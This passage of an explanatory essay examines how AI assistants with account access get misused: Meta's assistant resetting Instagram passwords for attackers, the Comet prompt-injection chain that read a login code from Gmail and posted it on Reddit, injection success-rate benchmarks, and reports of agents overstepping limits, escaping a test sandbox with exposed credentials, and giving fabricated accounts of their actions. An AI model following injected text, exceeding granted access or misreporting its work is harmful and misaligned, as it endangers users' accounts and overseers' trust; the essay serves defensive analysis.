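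The diagnosis matters because it determines the repair. If the problem were prompt injection, Meta might train the model to be more suspicious or filter out certain phrases. Neither would help much here, because an honest owner who has changed email provider types the same sentence as a thief. The information that separates them is in Meta's database, so the code that sends the link has to look there. Let $E(a)$ be the set of email addresses that the owner of account $a$ has already confirmed. The code should send a reset link for $a$ to an address $e$ only if

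$$e \in E(a).$$

An even simpler design would give the assistant a function that accepts only an account name. The function would look up the address itself, so neither the model nor the person in the chat could supply a different one.

This repair fails if the assistant can add an address to $E(a)$ for anyone who asks. In the videos, the attackers first asked the assistant to link a new address, which would then pass the check. Adding an address therefore needs at least as much proof as resetting the password. In its letter, Meta promises a check before any password reset but doesn't mention linking. The Decoder reports that the emergency fix disabled both functions, so Meta may have recognised the problem.

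### The same fault in business software

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to manage IT support and other internal requests. In January 2026, the security company AppOmni published details of a flaw that its researcher Aaron Costello had found in the software the previous October. The flaw, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher, is catalogued as CVE-2025-12420.

ServiceNow's customers can connect its chatbots to services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, so employees can make requests there. The outside service identifies itself with a secret. Costello told TechInformed that this secret was the same for every ServiceNow customer, so an attacker who had it could pose as the chat service to any of them. The attacker then needed only an employee's email address to make requests as that employee. ServiceNow didn't require a password or a second factor, and the attack also bypassed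 the company's central login.

Costello showed that an attacker with no account could have an AI agent create a new user with administrator permissions. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) instead reports that the researchers could create an AI agent with extra privileges. The first version is better supported because TechInformed quotes Costello directly. It is also more worrying, because the new administrator account would still exist after the flaw was fixed.

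ServiceNow describes the flaw more cautiously, saying that an attacker could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. This description, reproduced in GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws, is consistent with Costello's demonstration if the attacker impersonated an administrator.

Costello said every customer was at risk because ServiceNow supplied the AI agent by default, but the record limits the flaw to certain versions of two applications, Now Assist AI Agents and Virtual Agent API. In eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation*, Costello said nearly half of AppOmni's customers in the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used those applications. AppOmni sells security for this kind of software and benefits from alarming its buyers, but ServiceNow itself rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

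AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow updated most of the systems that it hosts for customers, according to SC Media. It also supplied updates to partners, companies that run the software on their own servers, and hosted customers with unusual configurations. The public record of the flaw appeared on 12 January 2026, and two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

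That finding is encouraging, but an attack might have been easy to miss. Costello warned that the conversation logs don't show whether someone had impersonated the user. An investigator would have to notice an unfamiliar network address, or a new account with an email address from outside the company.

Both companies treated an email address as proof of identity. An Instagram attacker supplied their own address, and Meta's system handled it as if it belonged to the account. A ServiceNow attacker would have supplied the victim's address, and the system would have treated the attacker as the victim. The ServiceNow attack didn't require fooling a model, so a more sceptical model would have made little difference. Costello pointed out that an attacker could do more damage at companies that had built more agents with powerful functions.

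### Where the check belongs

The code behind a function must check that the requester is allowed to use it, regardless of what the model inferred from the conversation. Meta's system broke this rule by sending a reset link to an address without checking that the address belonged to the account.

In the ServiceNow case, checking whether the requester was allowed to create administrators would not have stopped an attacker who was impersonating an administrator. A permission check is useless if the system is mistaken about who the requester is, so the code needs to get that identity from a login or another completed proof, not from a name or address that the model has copied from the chat. The same rule applies to other sensitive actions, but it is hardest to follow in account recovery, because the requester can't log in.

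### The owner who has lost the old address

Suppose a woman opened her Instagram account with a university email address that the university has since closed. She forgets her password and asks the assistant to send a reset link to her new address. Under Meta's promised fix, the system would refuse because the new address isn't on the account, even though she is telling the truth and the tool was meant to help people like her.

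Many owners of hacked accounts can't receive a reset link, because a thief may have replaced the email address on the account. A system that checks only the current address would then send the link to the thief. Meta can't treat these owners as rare exceptions, since it told Isaac and Tan that its automated support had increased the number of US and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in the previous year. Its system should remember recently removed addresses and let the owner use one of them to recover the account.

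The rule requires the woman to prove that the account is hers, which she may be able to do without access to her old address. She might still be logged in on a tablet, or the account might have her phone number. The Decoder suggests sending a notification to a device that the service has already verified. Software can check any of these without relying on the model to judge whether her story is convincing.

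If she has none of them, the service can ask for weaker evidence, such as an identity document or a short video of the person's face. But according to a security blog that The Decoder cites, attackers got past Meta's automated identity check by feeding victims' public photos into AI video generators. This claim rests on one blog, but it's plausible because people publish pictures of themselves on the service. A face check also doesn't help with company accounts, such as that of the cosmetics chain Sephora, which was reportedly among those taken over.

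A waiting period can add evidence about who owns the account. The service would send a warning to every address and device on the account, then wait several days before changing anything. If the woman is the owner and her old mailbox is closed, probably nobody will object, but if a thief made the request, the real owner has a chance to see the warning and cancel it. This works badly for accounts that nobody watches. A thief who already controls the account could also object to the real owner's request, so an objection should freeze the change and send the case to a person for review.

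In Krebs on Security, Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, compared the assistant with human support staff, whom attackers already trick into giving them access. Human review is therefore only a partial safeguard, though The Next Web claims that a human agent would have verified the requester's identity. Reviewers need to record the same kinds of proof that the software would require.

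The assistant can still explain the woman's options, collect her documents and open a case for her. The reset function should run only after a separate verification system records that she has passed, and the model should have no way to create that record. If she can't provide any proof, the service should refuse, even though some people it turns away will be telling the truth. It can turn away fewer honest users by asking users to add a second contact method while they can still log in.

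## How can a web page or message make an assistant change its user's account?

Meta's assistant let strangers take over accounts because the software behind it didn't check who was asking. An assistant that works in its user's browser session takes instructions from the real account owner, but it also reads text that other people wrote. If it follows an instruction in that text, it acts with the owner's login.

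Prompt injection can make a signed-in assistant open the user's mailbox, fill in forms and press buttons on any site where the user is logged in, whereas the worst result for a chat assistant without tools is usually a bad answer. The attacker doesn't need to lure the user to a web page, because anyone who knows the user's email address can email the instructions.

### Why the browser's own protections fail

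Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which generally prevents code from one site from reading what another site shows the same user. If someone has Reddit open in one tab and Gmail in another, a script on the Reddit page can't read the mail. WordPress similarly guards against changes made by hostile sites by requiring a nonce that those sites can't read.

These protections restrict websites but not the user, and the browser treats the assistant as the user. The assistant can open Gmail, which recognises the user's cookie and shows the mail. On a WordPress site, it can load the real settings page, which includes the nonce, and press the button. The hostile text passes from one site to the other through the model, which the same-origin policy doesn't cover. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, call such protections "effectively useless" against this kind of attack.

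### From a Reddit comment to an account

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a web browser. In July 2025, Chaikin found that the assistant built into Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, would follow instructions in web pages. The two published a demonstration in August.

The attack started with a Reddit comment that contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks it. The user opened the page and asked Comet to summarise it. Comet sent part of the page, including the hidden instructions, to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request.

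The user asked for the summary and did nothing else. The assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then went to a variant of Perplexity's web address, which the browser treated as a different site where the user wasn't logged in, and requested a one-time login code. Perplexity emailed the code to the user, and the assistant read it in Gmail, where the user was already logged in. It then posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could read them and log in.

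Perplexity sent the code to the owner's address, but the attacker could read the owner's mailbox through the assistant, so the check that would have stopped the Instagram attackers wouldn't have helped here. The assistant requested the code and posted a comment, which are both ordinary actions, and left the remaining steps to the attacker. It didn't change a password or a setting. Many other services also let people log in or reset a password by email, so an assistant that can read a mailbox could expose those accounts too.

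Chaikin and Sahib didn't report any real victims. Their employer, Brave, competes with Perplexity and was developing its own browsing assistant, but their account is detailed and Perplexity acknowledged the problem. Brave reported it on 25 July, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete, and on 13 August its tests suggested that a later fix had worked. After publishing on 20 August, Brave tested again and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

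According to SQ Magazine, Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw after working with Brave. Both companies may be right, because a fix can block one demonstrated attack while variations on it still work. Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity’s Comet that risked sensitive user data* wrongly dates Brave's report to 11 August, which is when Brave gave notice that it would publish. Other research groups reported flaws in Comet through October, according to PPC Land. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures showed the whole industry had the problem, and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser.

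### How often do these attacks work?

A success rate can mean the share of attempts that worked or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The second figure is usually much higher, and rises when testers allow more attempts. The rate also depends on whether the attackers could revise a failed attack.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a browser test with 129 scenarios. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems in order to test them, supplied the attacks and had ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic ran the models with no safeguards and then with "auto mode", which scans incoming material for injected instructions and uses a classifier to block dangerous actions. These are the results for models that reasoned at length before acting:

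| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Anthropic describes the test as adaptive but doesn't say whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks against auto mode itself. The zeros also apply only to users with auto mode on. Anthropic's Cowork product always scans incoming material, but the extra classifier comes with auto mode.

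A year after the Comet disclosure, Perplexity took part in a larger test, reported in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected injections from real web pages that a deployed browser agent had read. They then gave seven models 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, with one of these injections on each page. If the original text failed, an automated attacker studied the agent's actions and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all.

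The original texts succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. The revised texts succeeded on 31% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five models. Some of these attacks aimed only to distort the agent's answer. Attacks meant to change something, which is the danger with write access, succeeded 7.9% of the time against Sonnet 5, 28.5% against GPT-5.5 and 59% to 91% against the rest.

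Much of the apparent gap between Sonnet 5's result here and its far better result in Anthropic's test comes from how successes are counted. Anthropic's 0.93% is the share of attack attempts that succeeded, and those successes were spread over nine scenarios, or 7% of all scenarios tested. Chen and colleagues succeeded on a similar share of state-changing tasks, 7.9%. The match is partly luck, since the two tests used different attacks and different numbers of attempts.

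*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

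The security company Gray Swan and its partners later built a benchmark of 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks were fixed and were not adapted to the model under test. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 without safeguards, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that series.

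Comparisons between companies need care, especially when one of the companies publishes them. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was much easier to attack than Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, at 43.9%. But in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, Luna did slightly better, with 2.94% of attempts succeeding against 3.77% for Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, can also distort comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so its attacks may work less well on others. Some companies have published nothing to compare, including Google, which hadn't released any injection results for its Gemini 3 models by mid-2026, according to VentureBeat.

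### Why a low rate isn't safety

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Against a model that is ten times harder to attack, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. Those extra attempts are easy to get on a busy page, where every assistant that reads the attacker's comment counts as an attempt.

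Attacks could still succeed even where Anthropic's tests recorded no successes. If the true success rate were 0.23% and attempts were independent, a test of 1,290 attempts (ten in each of 129 scenarios) would produce no successes about one time in twenty. With a 0.23% success rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 300 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, however, and the formula can be badly wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger when a few scenarios account for most of the successes. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. The formula predicts at least one success in about two thirds of the scenarios, but all fifteen or so successes came in a single scenario. The formula also overstates the danger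 for an older model, Opus 4.5. A single strong attack succeeded against it in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula would put the chance of a success within 100 attempts at 99%, but Gray Swan measured 63%.

The formula can understate attackers' success when they learn from their failures. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the original injections worked on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5. The formula predicts success on about 27% of tasks after 64 independent attempts, but the revised attacks succeeded on 65%. For Sonnet 5, the formula predicts 73%, but the attacks succeeded on only 31%, so a vendor can't calculate a persistent attacker's success rate from the first-attempt rate alone.

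Different users' assistants also often run on the same model, so a text that works on one may well work on another. As a result, many attacks affect nobody and a few affect a great many people, but the average number of victims is no lower. If 100,000 assistants read a page and each has a 0.1% chance of following its instructions, the attacker can expect 100 victims whether or not the attempts are independent.

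Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life, since attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and risk detection with every attempt. This argument is reasonable for an attack on one company's private system, but weaker for a browser assistant that anyone can buy, because attackers can practise on their own accounts until they have a text that works.

### Will better training solve it?

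The best evidence that training helps is how quickly attack success rates have fallen. Without safeguards, 31.5% of browser attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, compared with 3.7% against Opus 5, released in July. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported similar or better results on every injection test, but warned that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

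Greater capability alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In the browser test, attacks succeeded about thirty times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, although Mythos 5 was the more powerful model. In the public contest, a model's family and training likewise mattered more than its general ability. Developers can therefore train for resistance directly. For its own testing, OpenAI has built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it trained by rewarding successful attacks.

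David C, by contrast, argues that language models are inherently confusable, which would mean that training can make successful attacks rarer but can't rule them out. A finding by Chen and colleagues fits this argument. They asked fifteen models to carry out tasks on pages with injections, and separately asked the same models whether each page contained an attack. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, it had correctly identified the attack in the separate test.

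With auto mode on, no browser-based prompt injection succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Almost a third of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but with auto mode on, attacks succeeded in only one scenario against Opus 4.8 and in none against Mythos 5. The safeguards around the model therefore made more difference in this test than the training did, although The Decoder's July headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, credits the model. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI had said in December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

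Auto mode isn't a hard limit either, because it relies on software to detect text or actions that look dangerous, and an attacker can try to fool that software too. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested eleven defences on one web agent and ten on another, using attacks that appeared as pop-ups on a page. Once the attacker adapted the pages to the defences, the attacks' average success rate was about 92% for both agents. Adapting the pages raised the success rate against one defence, SnapGuard, from 15.9% to 80.6% on one of the agents.

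Detectors also raise false alarms. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate of the general-purpose models that Chen and colleagues used as detectors, yet it flagged about one in seven harmless pages. Their own small detector flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of them, depending on the page's format. A person who gets a false warning on one page in seven will probably start ignoring the warnings or switch them off.

Limits on what an assistant can do are more reliable than defenses that depend on judging text. In the Comet demonstration, the user wanted a summary of one page. If Comet had given the assistant only that page and no ability to open other sites, the hidden comment could still have spoiled the summary, but the assistant couldn't have opened the mailbox, whatever the comment said. Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping such abilities separate from ordinary browsing and asking the user before sensitive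 steps such as sending an email.

On this evidence, training alone isn't enough to secure an assistant that can change who controls an account. Even the best models sometimes fail, an attacker can keep trying, and the damage from one successful attack may be permanent. A developer can remove that risk by not giving the assistant that ability.

Software limits can't replace training the model, because some jobs require the access that makes an attack possible. An assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers and write replies. Software can stop it from opening the bank's website or changing the recovery address, but can't easily detect whether a reply contains something the user would want to keep private. To prevent such leaks, the user still depends largely on the model to ignore instructions in strangers' messages.

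## When does an assistant overstep without any attacker?

An assistant can misuse its access even when its user is the account's real owner and everything it reads is harmless. Hatch seems to have done this during Meta's employee tests, when it went into Gmail and then changed the password of a health-tracking account.

### Reports from inside Meta

Kumari takes that incident from The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts* and lists several others from the same tests. Hatch sent an email without permission. It moved Chase Travel points into a hospitality account when the employee expected a different task. It also directed an employee to order from a scam website, and in another test it revealed a password kept in a dedicated Gmail account.

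The only source for the password change is one employee's report, which Kumari relays second-hand. Later Reuters reporting makes the claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Meta released Hatch in the United States as Muse on 8 September. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026), which carries a Reuters article, Meta had delayed the launch in April to make the product more secure. Employees were still posting internally about serious flaws the week of the release. In one case, the agent was asked to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos.

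By November, Reuters had reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions since the launch, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. One employee wrote that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta called Reuters' examples "isolated incidents". The posts can't show whether that's true, because people write them when something goes wrong and nobody counted the errands that went well. Meta also says its employees use different versions of Muse from the public (Ma, 2026, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*).

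### A goal without limits

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to Boston 25 News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Muse agreed to a pickup without his knowledge and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

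Each of these steps helped to sell the keyboard, which was the job. A human helper would have checked with Robb before giving a stranger his address, without being told to. People leave most limits out of a request because they expect the listener to know them, so an assistant has to infer them.

A request can also be unclear about where the result should go. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes Shane Mac, a startup chief executive who used Grok Bot, an agent made by SpaceXAI. One of his agents had read-only access to his bank accounts, and a separate one was linked to his company's Slack. An employee told him that his account balances had appeared in a team Slack message. Mac wrote that the agent had handled an ambiguous instruction badly, and Mint reports that it confused chat groups with similar names. Read-only access kept the agent from moving his money, but it didn't restrict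 where the balances could be sent.

Limits that developers write into software can have similar gaps. Annica Benning asked Instinct, an assistant from a small startup, to suggest alternatives to a swimsuit she had returned. Instinct sent her a link to approve its choice, then bought a bikini, although she says she never approved it. She thinks this happened because Instinct requires approval for credit card payments, and this purchase used store credit. If she is right, the developers tied approval to a payment method when they should have required it for every purchase. The model may have tried to buy things without approval before, and Benning may not have noticed because the approval link stopped it.

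Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct sent an innocuous email from her account without checking with her, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*. She disconnected her email in response. Her report and Benning's each rely on one person's word. Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, later said it had made changes to prevent some actions, which suggests it found something to fix.

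### Access that serves a second purpose

Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she said she had never given Muse access to other apps. Reuters asked staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to help reproduce the behavior. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages through its permission to see push notifications. On an Apple laptop, it read them by combining screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

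The Signal case is better supported than the others because people outside Meta reproduced part of it in these tests. But the testers asked Muse to read the messages, so the employee's report is still the only evidence that Muse did so unprompted.

Meta and Google both said that Android users must deliberately grant access to notifications, but a colleague of the employee had found that Muse had this permission by default. She may have approved it during setup without realising what it covered. People who allow access to notifications are probably thinking of reminders and alerts, but it also exposes the text of private messages from apps they never connected.

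### How a mailbox opens other accounts

Other services send codes and links to a mailbox to check who owns the address, as Android Authority's *Goodbye, OTPs and magic links* explains. This makes access to the mailbox even more powerful. The Comet demonstration exploited this with hostile text, but an assistant can also use those codes and links on an ordinary errand.

Suppose a man connects his mailbox to an assistant so that it can sort his newsletters. Later he asks it to fetch last month's sleep data from a health-tracking site. The site requires a password, which the assistant doesn't have, so it clicks "Forgot password". The site emails a reset link. The assistant opens the link, sets a new password, which stops the man's old one from working, then signs in and fetches the data. The site has checked that whoever requested the reset can read the account owner's mail, and the mail service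 has checked that the assistant may read it.

Kumari doesn't give the steps of the Hatch incident, but this sequence would explain why a visit to Gmail came before the password change.

The assistant in this example never needed permission to send or delete mail. The mail service's "read-only" access therefore gives it write access to any account that sends reset links to that address and asks for no other proof. Requiring a code from an app on the owner's phone prevents this, but emailing the code doesn't, because the assistant can read it along with the link. If one of the accounts is a second mailbox, the assistant can also reach accounts that send their reset links there.

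Use of a login code is harder to notice than use of a reset link, because the code lets the assistant in without changing the password. A sign-up code lets it create a new account in the owner's name. According to Captain Compliance, a compliance vendor, Anita Kirkovska reported that Instinct took a sign-up code from email to finish a reservation on Resy, a restaurant-booking service. This is again one person's report. If she had asked for the table, it's debatable whether Instinct overstepped, but she was worried that it treated a security code as ordinary text it could use.

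Rishi Bhargava gives a similar warning in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, listing email first among the things people should be careful about sharing with an agent. He co-founded Descope, an identity security company, so he gains if people worry about this, but his argument still holds because it follows from how password resets work.

Meta has reportedly built a vault that holds reset links and two-factor codes. This should help if the vault keeps them away from the model, but the software first has to recognise the messages that contain them, and every service words those messages differently. It also has to cover every way a code can arrive. Phones often show login codes in notifications, which is where Muse found the Signal messages. Kumari doesn't describe how the vault handles either problem.

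Google has begun to replace emailed verification codes. Its Verified Email feature lets an Android app check a cryptographic credential stored on the user's device, so no code arrives in the mailbox for an assistant to find. Apps can use it for account recovery as well as sign-up. However, it covers only consumer Gmail accounts and may not help when the assistant operates the phone itself.

Disconnecting a mailbox from an assistant doesn't necessarily delete what the assistant has already copied. Claire Vo, an AI product founder, reported that the assistant Instinct summarised her emails three hours after she disconnected it from her Google account. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675*, the last stored email dated from before the disconnection, so there is no confirmation that Instinct could still read new mail. Old login codes in such a copy are mostly useless because they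 expire quickly, but a password that someone emailed to themselves works until they change it.

### Training that rewards finishing

Developers train models for this kind of work partly by rewarding completed tasks. If the sleep-data request were a training exercise and the grader checked only whether the data arrived, an attempt that stopped at the login page to ask the user would score nothing, while one that reset the password would get full marks. After many such exercises, the model would become more likely to reset passwords. The developer can prevent this by penalising the reset, but has to anticipate it and all the other shortcuts that access to a mailbox makes possible.

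This explanation fits the iCloud incident, in which the agent got past a guardrail to answer a question about toys. It is a guess for Hatch and Instinct, since outsiders don't know how their developers trained the models. Confusion between two similar names is enough to explain the case of Mac's bank balances.

The clearest examples of a model working around an obstacle come from tests. In July, OpenAI's models were supposed to stay off the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. Kumari reports that they got online through a package manager, a program that fetches software components, and then used publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials to run code on the company's servers. Finding the credentials didn't give the models permission to use them, just as finding a password reset link in a mailbox doesn't give an assistant permission to open it.

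### How often does it happen?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity challenges with several AI agents. Kumari describes a study in which researchers found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Some agents tried to deceive or target real people, and some tried to plant malicious code. The systems included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kumari gives no separate figures for them.

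Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14% if the runs were independent. The difference in tasks limits how well this figure applies to consumer products more than the statistical uncertainty does. A cybersecurity challenge requires the agent to break into something, which is much closer to misconduct than booking a restaurant.

Google disclosed a similar problem with Gemini. During an evaluation in May, the model guessed credentials for websites that it took to be part of the test, according to Khaleej Times' *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026). The websites belonged to three real organisations, which Google didn't name. Google says the model stopped in all three cases. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic disclosed that agents in its tests took unauthorised actions on government sites to fill out visa applications,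 and sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about a homicide.

These events show that models from several companies will go beyond their limits while working on an assigned task. Neither these events nor the reports from Meta's employees and Instinct's users show how often a consumer assistant changes a password during an errand. A more useful test would be to give an agent a simulated mailbox and a set of accounts, assign it ordinary errands, including some it could finish only by resetting a password, and count how often it stops to ask.

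### The assistant's own explanation

Someone who finds an unexpected change will probably ask the assistant about it. The model generates a new answer from whatever is in its context, and that answer may well be accurate if the context includes a record of the functions it called. Without that record, the model can still write a fluent explanation, and the user has no way to tell the difference.

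When Vo asked Instinct why it could still summarise her mail, it replied that it stored the emails in plain text for later searches. Captain Compliance repeats this detail. Instinct probably did keep copies, since it could still summarise the emails. But a model doesn't normally have information about how its operator's servers store files, so the plain-text claim needs confirmation from someone who does.

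Muse has also told users about transactions that never took place. It gave one Meta employee balances for accounts at Capital One and Charles Schwab in the middle of messages about fishing weather. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team replied that Muse appeared to be making such things up because of built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. Ma, summarising Reuters' reporting, writes that Meta's explanation was confirmed, but Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real.

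Even an assistant's accurate confession is a poor guide to what it will do next. In February, an open-source agent called OpenClaw nearly wiped out the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, while ignoring her instructions to stop, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. The agent later wrote that it had violated her instructions and had saved a hard rule to get approval first. It added, "It won't happen again", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. But the saved rule was just more text for the model to read, and the model had already failed to follow the instructions Yue typed.

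A vendor's summary of an incident can also be misleading. Futurism reports that an in-house agent at Meta posted an answer on an internal forum without approval from the employee who had prompted it. Another employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive data they weren't authorised to see. Meta said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", but posting that response was the action nobody had approved.

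The software that carries out the model's requests can keep a better record. It can log the time, function, values and result of each call in a file that the model can't edit. For the bank balances, this log could show whether Muse retrieved the figures or generated them with no source. The vendor controls the file, so records held elsewhere also help the owner. In the sleep-data example, the health site's records could show when someone requested the reset, and the mail service's records could show which program opened the message.

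## What should count as the user's consent?

The Meta employee whose Signal messages reached Muse may have approved access to notifications during setup. If so, Meta could claim that she had consented, and she could reply that she had never agreed to let Muse receive her Signal messages. Consent means a user's informed agreement, given in advance, to an assistant having a certain kind of access. It covers actions nobody has thought of yet, so it needs stricter conditions than approval of a single action.

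An agreement should count as consent only if the user is asked before access is granted and is told who will receive it, what it permits, and how long it lasts. The user must be able to refuse without losing unrelated functions, and to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. The person who agrees must also be entitled to grant the access.

### Why each condition matters

The timing of a consent request matters because a program can send a credential elsewhere as soon as the credential exists. A user who is asked afterwards, as Waaijer says happened with Rank Math's terms box, can no longer prevent that.

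Users also need to know whom they are trusting. "Our AI assistant" could involve the plugin's developer, the group that owns the developer and the company that runs the model. WordPress shows a program's name on its approval screen, but the program supplies that name. The program can also send an identifier, which WordPress describes as "strictly on the honor system". A dishonest program could use a trusted company's name, so the platform should check the name before displaying it.

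A request for consent should describe what the credential allows as well as what the vendor plans to do with it. If the vendor wants the credential to "answer your support questions" but the credential allows its holder to change anything on the site, the user needs to know that too, because a thief who copies the credential could use all of that access.

An end date helps because people forget what they have approved. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) asked 214 people to look at the list of outside apps and services with access to their Google accounts. Of these people, 79% said they rarely or never reviewed their apps, and after seeing the list, 95% wanted a reminder at least once a year. They were also much more likely to want to keep an app they had used recently, so ending access after a period of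 disuse would mostly remove apps that people no longer want. The study predates today's assistants, but people can forget an assistant's access just as easily.

If a user would lose something unrelated by refusing access, a "yes" may only show that they needed the other thing. An assistant that edits titles can't work without edit access, so it is fair for a user who refuses that access to lose the assistant. Help articles don't require an administrator's password to work, so it would be unfair to withhold them from a user who refuses to share one.

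Consent should be easy to withdraw, because otherwise the vendor keeps access after the user has changed their mind. If approval takes one click but withdrawal means searching every administrator's profile, many people will never finish the search. Withdrawal must also invalidate the credential, which closing the chat window may not do.

### Help pages, terms and updates

Opening a help page shows only that someone wants help, since they would click the same link if the page had no assistant. Typing a question implies slightly more. Someone who asks why their sitemap is broken presumably expects the assistant to look at the sitemap, which is public anyway, but wouldn't expect it to take an administrator's password.

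General terms are a poor way to get consent because a user can't reject a clause about credentials and accept the rest. Products whose purpose is to provide account access are a partial exception. Someone who signs up for a service that manages several WordPress sites from one place knows that it will log in to those sites, but still needs to see which rights it gets and for how long.

Consent is harder to judge for updates, because an owner who installed a plugin years ago agreed to run its developer's code. Automatic updates arguably extend that agreement to new features on the site. But an agent that sends a credential to the developer's servers gives access to people and machines the owner never agreed to let in. The developer can include the agent in the update but leave it off until someone wants to use it. The same update may also fix security holes, as Rank Math's did, so it isn't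 fair to tell owners to refuse it.

Sometimes a vendor asks for permission to read and later wants to make changes. If the credential already allows changes, as an application password does, a careless vendor could start making them without asking again.

That vendor couldn't fairly rely on the earlier agreement, because people treat reading and writing as different decisions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 76.6% more carefully checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A vendor that wants to add write access therefore needs to ask again, and if the user refuses, the read-only assistant should keep working as before.

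Even a request for read access can cover more than the user expects. An assistant that can read a mailbox can also read password-reset links, so a request for mail access should mention them.

The vendor should ask for consent again when the recipient, the rights or the duration changes. Switching to another company's model would therefore require a new request if that company will see the site's data. The vendor needn't ask again every time it fixes a bug or improves the model.

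### Who can agree for an organisation?

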